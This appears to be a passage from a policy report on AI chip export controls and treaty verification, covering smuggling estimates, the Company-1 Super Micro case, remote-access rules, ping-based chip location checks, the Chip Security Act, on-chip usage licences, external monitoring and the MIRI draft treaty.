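ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is in H100 equivalents, not individual chips, so it is not the even closer match it appears to be. Many of the smuggled chips are newer and faster than the H100, so each counts as more than one H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

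Epoch AI's published estimate blends two calculations. The first started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second calculation multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000.

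The first calculation depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle value of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases put 200,000 chips in China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at a 10% rate.

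The three estimates are also not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for counting dealers' sales, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. However, large-scale smuggling is not in doubt. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China.

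An export regulator can work with estimates this rough because it aims to make acquiring chips slower and more expensive for China. The estimates would be little use for verifying a treaty limit, because Epoch AI's range is about 1.3 million H100 equivalents wide, or about 165 times the hypothetical significant quantity of 7,900 chips.

### The buyer called Company-1

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and others who worked there. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that they sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company ("Company-1") and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI puts the total at roughly 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China, all from April and May 2025.

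The record of ownership was accurate up to Company-1, which ordered the servers, but not after the next transfer. Prosecutors say Company-1 had no room to store or use so many machines, and that brokers working with the defendants passed them on. A registry that relied on the buyer to report the next transfer would still have listed the servers under Company-1's name.

Inspectors might have caught this by comparing the orders with the buyer's buildings and power supply, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's growth medium with what its hospitals needed. This method works well against a company with no real use for the goods, but it is harder to apply to a genuine cloud business. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 onwards, but when Nvidia surveyed its sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is more than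 a third of the imports. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that no processors were diverted.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace other likely routes for AI chips into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. An investigator who watched only the largest cloud companies would miss some of these routes.

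### Years of computing from one delivery

Suppose smugglers deliver 10,000 chips before police break up the ring. If the chips match those in the earlier examples, their new owner can still complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP over the next five years. An exporter can stop a customer's production by withholding the next delivery of a consumable, but the owner of a working chip can keep using it without further deliveries.

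Every chip can also be resold. In July 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China, and a month later the New York Times found a similar number. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. Each resale adds another owner whom American investigators would have to identify, usually without help from the Chinese authorities. A chemical can also be resold many times, but once someone has used it, there are no further owners to identify.

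Durability helps investigators in one way, because a chip and its serial number still exist years later. When investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they often learn about past deliveries too, but knowing that a chip reached China in 2024 does not help them recover it.

Exporters also keep some leverage because chips age. Smugglers' customers want the latest models. When the Financial Times investigated the trade in 2025, the most sought-after chip was the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about two and a half H100s. Owners also need spare parts, software updates and technical support, which the manufacturer can refuse to provide.

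Suppliers probably have more leverage after sale over the machines that make chips than over the chips themselves. A company can replace a broken chip through the same dealers who sold it, and software it has already installed keeps working. Chipmaking machines need regular specialist maintenance, which gives the supplier some of the control that repeat deliveries give over a consumable. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would restrict the servicing of these machines in China as well as their sale.

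An exporter's leverage also depends on the customer wanting its products. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s to China eases the country's shortage of computing power in the short term but does not seem to have changed its drive to make its own chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) summarises in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence.

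### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without owning them by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Its engineers send data and instructions over the internet and download the finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia under their lawful owner's name, so an inspector checking serial numbers would find every chip where it should be.

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed data centres to provide computing to companies based in China, as long as the customer was not under sanctions and the work was not for a prohibited purpose. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU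 Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance.

That unit measures capacity by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and take more than ten years to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

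The threshold therefore keeps large training runs slow, but a customer might rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres. To prevent abuse, the rule adds together data centres networked to work as one. A large training run needs many connected chips, so splitting rentals among unconnected sites would help a customer more with small jobs than with one big run.

The new rule also covers how chips are used after they are sold. If a data centre that had only local customers later starts selling significant computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

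Compliance with the data-centre rule is much harder to check. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, but this exemption relies on data centres to report truthfully what their customers are running. Operators must also investigate who ultimately owns each customer, but a Chinese company could rent through a front company, just as Company-1 allegedly bought servers for others. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), so American officials are unlikely to get Beijing's help checking compliance.

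### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Many American lawmakers want exported chips to report their location. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed how well this would work. They considered inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to determine its own location. They judged each method on its accuracy, security and repeatability, and on whether its results could be verified. Only in-person inspections and ping-based verification passed.

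In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply after four milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Several servers together can narrow the area further. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there, so it could not pass for a chip in a Singapore data centre.

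A determined smuggler might defeat the location check by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and using it on another device in Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. It also cites CSET's figure for accuracy, about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour.

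CSET concludes that a ping-based system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The researchers compared it with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. They still recommend a small number of inspections to follow up on suspicious replies, which are not proof of diversion. They expect the system to help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but cannot say how much smuggling it would deter.

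They also want a single organisation to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether a chip that sent a ping from Jakarta belonged there. Location verification would also help keep the record accurate.

Even a perfect location-tracking system would not show who was using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify. The November rule on remote access depends on the user and the use, so location pings would do little to enforce it.

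Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on signed reports from the chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool if they rent out its chips, but gave no start date. The tool covered more than 100,000 processors at the time, a small fraction of those in use. It can obtain signed reports only from Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, so it would not show the H100s and H200s that smugglers took to China in 2024.

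### The Chip Security Act

Since May 2025, Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries.

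Besides ping-based verification, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or periodic certification by an American company that it still controls all its chips. These options differ greatly in strength. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. A certificate from an American cloud company might be quite reliable, but one from Company-1 would have been worthless.

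The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia later decided to require its own tool abroad, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, although that tool is less demanding than a ping-based system. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the bill to the annual defence bill has limited debate.

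On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to that defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Both houses still had to vote on the final text, and the president had to sign it.

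If the bill becomes law in December and the department uses the full year, the requirement will start in December 2027. Chips smuggled into China before then would keep working without meeting it.

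## Metering and monitoring what AI chips do

Limiting AI training requires accounting for how long chips run as well as for the chips themselves. One way to do this is to build chips that stop after a permitted amount of calculation. Inspectors could also monitor the data centre without modifying the chips, and compare their observations with the operator's declarations.

### An allowance that runs out

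*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence. Its allowance of operations is zero each time it powers on. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licence issuer, who might be a national regulator or a group of governments. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the chip stops when it reaches zero. The owner cannot use a licence twice, because each request contains a new random number.

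The issuer never has to send a stop signal, which matters for stolen chips because they may be offline, shielded from radio signals and in an unknown place.

Metering of this kind gives a reusable machine an input that it uses up. In one respect, this allowance is more strictly consumable than uranium, because an owner cannot recover spent FLOP, whereas a government can recover uranium from a dismantled warhead. The scarcity is artificial, though, and lasts only while the lock works, the key stays secret and the issuer is willing to refuse a renewal.

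The issuer could keep a material balance for the allowance:

allowance left = opening allowance + licences issued − operations performed

If the meters work, the chips cannot have performed more operations than the issuer licensed, so the issuer knows the upper limit without measuring the operations. The chips may have performed fewer, for example because in Petrie's design switching a chip off erases its remaining allowance.

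### What a shared allowance limits

Suppose a treaty body sets a shared cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for the owner of 10,000 chips. The issuer keeps a running total of their use and renews each chip's licence every few days until the total reaches the cap. At the speed and utilisation of the earlier examples, the chips could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without a cap. They would therefore reach the cap in 145 days, and the owner could not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that year. Buying more metered chips would not help, because their use would count towards the same cap.

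After y years, the chips can have performed at most 5 × 10²⁵ × y FLOP. The ceiling still rises with time, but only when the issuer renews the allowance, and each renewal appears in the account, as a delivery of uranium does. Over five years the owner could complete two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP instead of six, or none if the issuer stopped renewing after the first year.

The cap does not control how the owner divides the total, as the table shows for one year's work by the 10,000 chips.

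| Shared yearly allowance, in FLOP | Days until it runs out | Possible runs of 10²⁶ | Possible runs of 10²⁴ | Possible runs of 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Never | 1 | 126 | 12,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 145 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 29 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²³ | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

If the treaty banned runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance in the second row would work. If it banned runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, only the allowance in the last row would prevent them, and it would leave the chips idle for all but three days a year. Under a larger allowance, the owner could use 10²⁵ FLOP for 1,000 permitted jobs or ten forbidden ones, and the issuer's ledger would show the same total. The total also would not distinguish training from inference or climate modelling.

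A usage cap is therefore enough on its own only if the smallest forbidden run takes more computation than all the lawful work the owner needs to do. If it takes less, someone must also determine which operations belonged to which job.

### Three designs for a meter

Petrie would spread thousands of small licence checks, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and would disable it if there were no allowance. A cheater would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Each block would count only its own part of the chip's work, so a treaty would also need an agreed way to convert these counts into FLOP.

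Petrie's main assumed opponent is a secret group with about a billion dollars that is trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A government that openly attacks chips it already holds is a harder case, and a more relevant one for a treaty between great powers.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a separate guarantee processor instead. It would sit next to the AI chip in a protective case and check the chip's work against agreed rules, which the parties could update. In the strongest version, the data moving between chips would pass through it. The guarantee processor could therefore add up the FLOP that many chips use on one training run, which a plain allowance cannot do.

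To verify past use, inspectors would need only a case that reveals tampering. To guarantee how a chip will be used in the future, the case would also have to disable the chip when someone broke in. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of more than 1% to 2% would significantly burden developers, though the threshold would be 5% where a regulation required the device.

The cheapest option is to use counters that chips already have. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the H100 can track its FLOP, memory accesses and power use. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's firmware. The paper considers them the weakest of the three designs against a dishonest owner. It suggests using them for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

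### Readiness and development time

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods of governing AI on a four-step scale. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. These are the ratings that matter most here:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
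| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Classifying jobs by their pattern of chip use | Deployable now with a cooperative operator; near-term with a dishonest one |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Checkable records of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
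| Large runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative |

Most of the methods that Ansari considers best suited to verifying a treaty still require R&D. The main exceptions are physical inspection and power monitoring. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies or governments may have more advanced, undisclosed designs.

The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If they began in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments have the leverage to require such features because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

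Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for hardware built into new chips. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. Onni Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

### Watching from outside the chip

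*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's principle that a declaration must be correct and complete. Inspectors would check that declared work was what the operator claimed, and that nobody was doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. They could do much of this without new AI chips, by using power meters, the data centre's own records, devices that copy network traffic, and computers that repeat a sample of the work.

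To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Software can also use power and network measurements to classify jobs. In tests it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, it would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it.

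Electricity meters on each server can show how many chip-days a site used. Inspectors can then compare those chip-days with the declared work, which is the compute accounting described in the first section. But they must assume how efficiently the chips worked.

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. An honest operator achieves 40% utilisation and declares all the work done, about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors also assume 40%, the declaration accounts for every chip-day. If they suspect that a skilled operator could reach 50%, they would calculate that the same work needed only 240,000 chip-days, leaving 60,000 unaccounted for. At 50% utilisation, those 60,000 chip-days could have been used for a secret run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

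The apparent gap is 20% of the account, even though nothing was diverted. The IAEA expects even a plutonium reprocessing plant to close its balance with a standard error of 1%. Baker and his colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the efficiency operators have achieved in practice, and helping honest operators reach it. This would narrow the gap, but they still expect significant uncertainty.

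A power meter gives inspectors much better evidence that a chip was switched on than of how many operations it performed, because the energy needed per operation depends on the kind of work, the temperature and the chip's design. Baker and colleagues conclude that checks from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing.

People who work at data centres are another source of information. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and inspectors could interview them or give them a safe way to report violations. Governments could start such programmes without new technology, though the results would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal they were. Iraq's government admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel defected.

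### Re-running a sample of the work

Power meters cannot show whether the chips ran the declared job. Inspectors could test this by rerunning part of the job and checking whether they get the declared result.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how two rival governments might monitor AI chips with equipment added to existing data centres. Devices called network taps would copy the data entering and leaving each group of AI servers, turn it into short digital fingerprints, and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The operator would keep the data itself but could not change it later without changing its fingerprint.

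Inspectors would then pick fingerprints at random. The operator would have to put the matching data into an isolated computing room inside the data centre, where each government's own computers would repeat the work and check it against the rules. A result would leave the room only if the two sets of computers agreed. The operator would fail the test outright if it could not produce the data. If the repeated work gave a different result, the governments would have to investigate, because a software fault could be the cause.

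Sampling keeps the cost low. Imagine that 10,000 chips work all year and that one run of 10²⁴ FLOP is hidden behind false records. At 40% utilisation, the run takes up about 0.8% of the year's chip time. If inspectors repeat n randomly chosen chip-hours, and a false record always fails the test, their chance of catching the run is:

1 − (1 − 0.0079)ⁿ

Sampling about 290 of 87.6 million chip-hours gives a 90% chance of detection. Real tests would be less reliable. Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so inspectors may have to accept small differences. Researchers have also shown that an operator might pass simple versions of the test with false records, so inspectors would need further checks.

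The calculation also assumes that the forbidden work appears in the records under another name. Inspectors cannot select an hour that was never recorded, so they would still need power meters or taps to confirm that the records were complete.

Cankaya wants a system that uses parts already on the market, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10% as much as the computers it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The design is still a draft, published for criticism, and it depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

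| Method | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness | New AI chips needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Which chips ran, and for how long | Cannot identify the job | No |
| Data-centre records | Who used the chips, and for what declared purpose | Depend on the operator's honesty | No |
| Network taps | What data moved between computers | The most thorough versions need redesigned network hardware | No |
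| Repeating sampled work | Whether a declared job gave the declared result | Misses unrecorded work | No |
| Existing chip counters | How many operations a chip performed | Not designed to resist the owner | No |
| Guarantee processor | How much computing one run used, and whether it followed the rules | No working prototype | Not if engineers can add it to existing ones |
| Embedded licence checks | The most that a chip can have calculated | Cannot identify the job | Yes |

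### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed plan for combining these methods is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty whose rules for listing and moving chips were described earlier. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to postpone AI that far exceeds human ability until developers can make it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions of its technical body.

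Article IV sets limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI or self-driving cars. An operation on numbers longer than 16 bits would count as more than one FLOP. An operation on 8-bit numbers would count as a full FLOP, so a developer could not reduce its total by using shorter numbers.

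These limits are low enough that, by the researchers' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The researchers chose that figure partly to leave a margin for training methods that need less computing each year, and the treaty would also restrict research into such methods.

Article V would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be at a declared, monitored site. The next table shows why, using the draft's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which make the chips faster than in the earlier examples.

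| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The treaty relies on counting chips outside the declared sites. Nobody would monitor how the owner of 16 H100s used them, but a banned run on that many chips would take two years. A count would be almost useless inside a declared site, because 10,000 chips could complete a banned run in a little over a day.

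Article VII requires continuous verification of how the chips in declared sites are used. The methods could include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, declarations of each job, repeated samples of the work, and mechanisms on the chips. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the chips could still run finished models but could not train efficiently.

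If the technical body decided that it could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This is the draft's most practical rule, because inspectors can tell whether a server is drawing power even if they cannot tell training from other work.

### Why the treaty needs both accounts

Baker and colleagues point out that a simple cap on how many chips each party owns would not require checks on how the chips are used. Inspectors would only have to establish that nobody had hidden chips. The MIRI draft instead caps training, which requires both a chip count and a record of use because each covers a gap in the other.

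The use record covers only declared sites, so 1,000 H100s missing from the register could complete a banned run in 12 days while the records of every declared site remained accurate. But a perfect register alone would not reveal a 28-hour run on chips that never left their racks.

The register is weakest for small groups of chips. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Yet 100 H100s could reach the banned level in four months. To make new chips harder to hide, the treaty would also have inspectors follow them from the factory, and its governing council could cap members' annual chip production.

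The use record would have to be very precise. At the 40% utilisation of the earlier examples, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than 1% of the computing 10,000 chips can do in a year, while even the honest operator in the compute-accounting example had an apparent gap of 20%. Totals alone therefore could not enforce the limit, so inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs. Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, argues that totals are too coarse to expose secret AI development and that inspectors should be able to identify every piece of AI work.

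The treaty would also leave much computing power in place. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a banned run the same day, whereas the 2015 deal was supposed to keep Iran at least a year from enough material for a bomb. The comparison is inexact because passing 10²⁴ FLOP would not by itself produce a dangerous AI. The draft accepts that the time to respond might be short. It considers destroying the chips but chooses monitoring, arguing that this would preserve the benefits of existing AI and that other governments could more easily disable chips gathered in a few known places.

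### Chips that have no meter

Meters built into future chips would not cover the millions of chips already sold, and a fixed limit would still have to cover those chips after they became too old for the most advanced AI. Governments could replace the older chips, but Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to add equipment outside the chip. Engineers could add power meters and network taps to existing servers, and perhaps replace a server's network card with one that works as a guarantee processor. Precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

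MIRI's researchers are optimistic that engineers could add security features to existing chips in one to two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until those features are ready, they expect inspectors to stay on site or owners to keep the chips switched off. Both options would be expensive for owners but could be carried out with existing technology.

### Secrecy

The best evidence of what a chip did is also what its owner most wants to protect, and may include a company's training methods, its customers' messages or military data. Under Article IV of the draft treaty, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its code and training data. The staff could not take away storage devices or data, but they could remember what they had read. The researchers list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's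 risks.

Cankaya's design would disclose much less. Confidential data would stay in the data centre, and if a sample passed the test, the inspectors might learn only that it had passed. New START similarly let the host cover warheads while inspectors counted them.

The design is harder to engineer, because each side must trust a result that comes partly from the other side's computers. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic equipment that two rival governments could both trust. Cankaya reports that they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The design therefore has each government use its own computers and compare the results. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as fused strands of glass fibre, which they can examine under a microscope.

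Developers would find it hardest to protect their secrets when inspectors noticed something wrong. Baker and his colleagues suggest that inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then test more samples, and finally ask to read the code. An innocent developer with an unexplained software fault might therefore have to reveal more than a guilty one whose records looked normal.

Military and intelligence data centres are a particular problem. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, which its drafters concede could seem unfair. It could also weaken the checks where a rival had most reason to worry. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, saying they were military.

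### Training spread across many sites

Monitoring a few large data centres works best if large training runs have to take place in them, which is becoming less certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest runs.

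The draft treaty would forbid owners from linking small groups of chips into a larger one and restrict research into training methods that avoid monitored sites. It also defines the 16-chip limit by combined memory as well as speed, to make training across scattered groups harder. Governments would have to enforce these rules through sales records, investigations and informers, because nobody would monitor the small groups.

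Usage licences would work better for scattered chips, because a chip uses up its allowance wherever it is. Ten sites sharing one allowance could not do more computation in total than a single site with the same allowance. The issuer would still need other evidence to discover that the ten sites were working on the same model.

### Who issues the licences

An issuer that can refuse a licence can shut down another country's computers. If the issuer lost every copy of its signing keys, those computers would shut down permanently, and if someone stole the keys, the allowance would no longer limit anything. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the power to refuse licences to the few countries that make them.

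Petrie suggests dividing the keys so that several parties must cooperate to sign a licence. This would keep any single government from issuing itself unlimited licences, but a few governments acting together could still withhold them from a rival.

Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement, in which a small, known set of the owner's chips would approve the licences while the other side monitored every request. Each licence would still create an entry in the account. The other side could see the owner exceed its allowance but could not stop it, roughly like an IAEA inspector at an enrichment plant.
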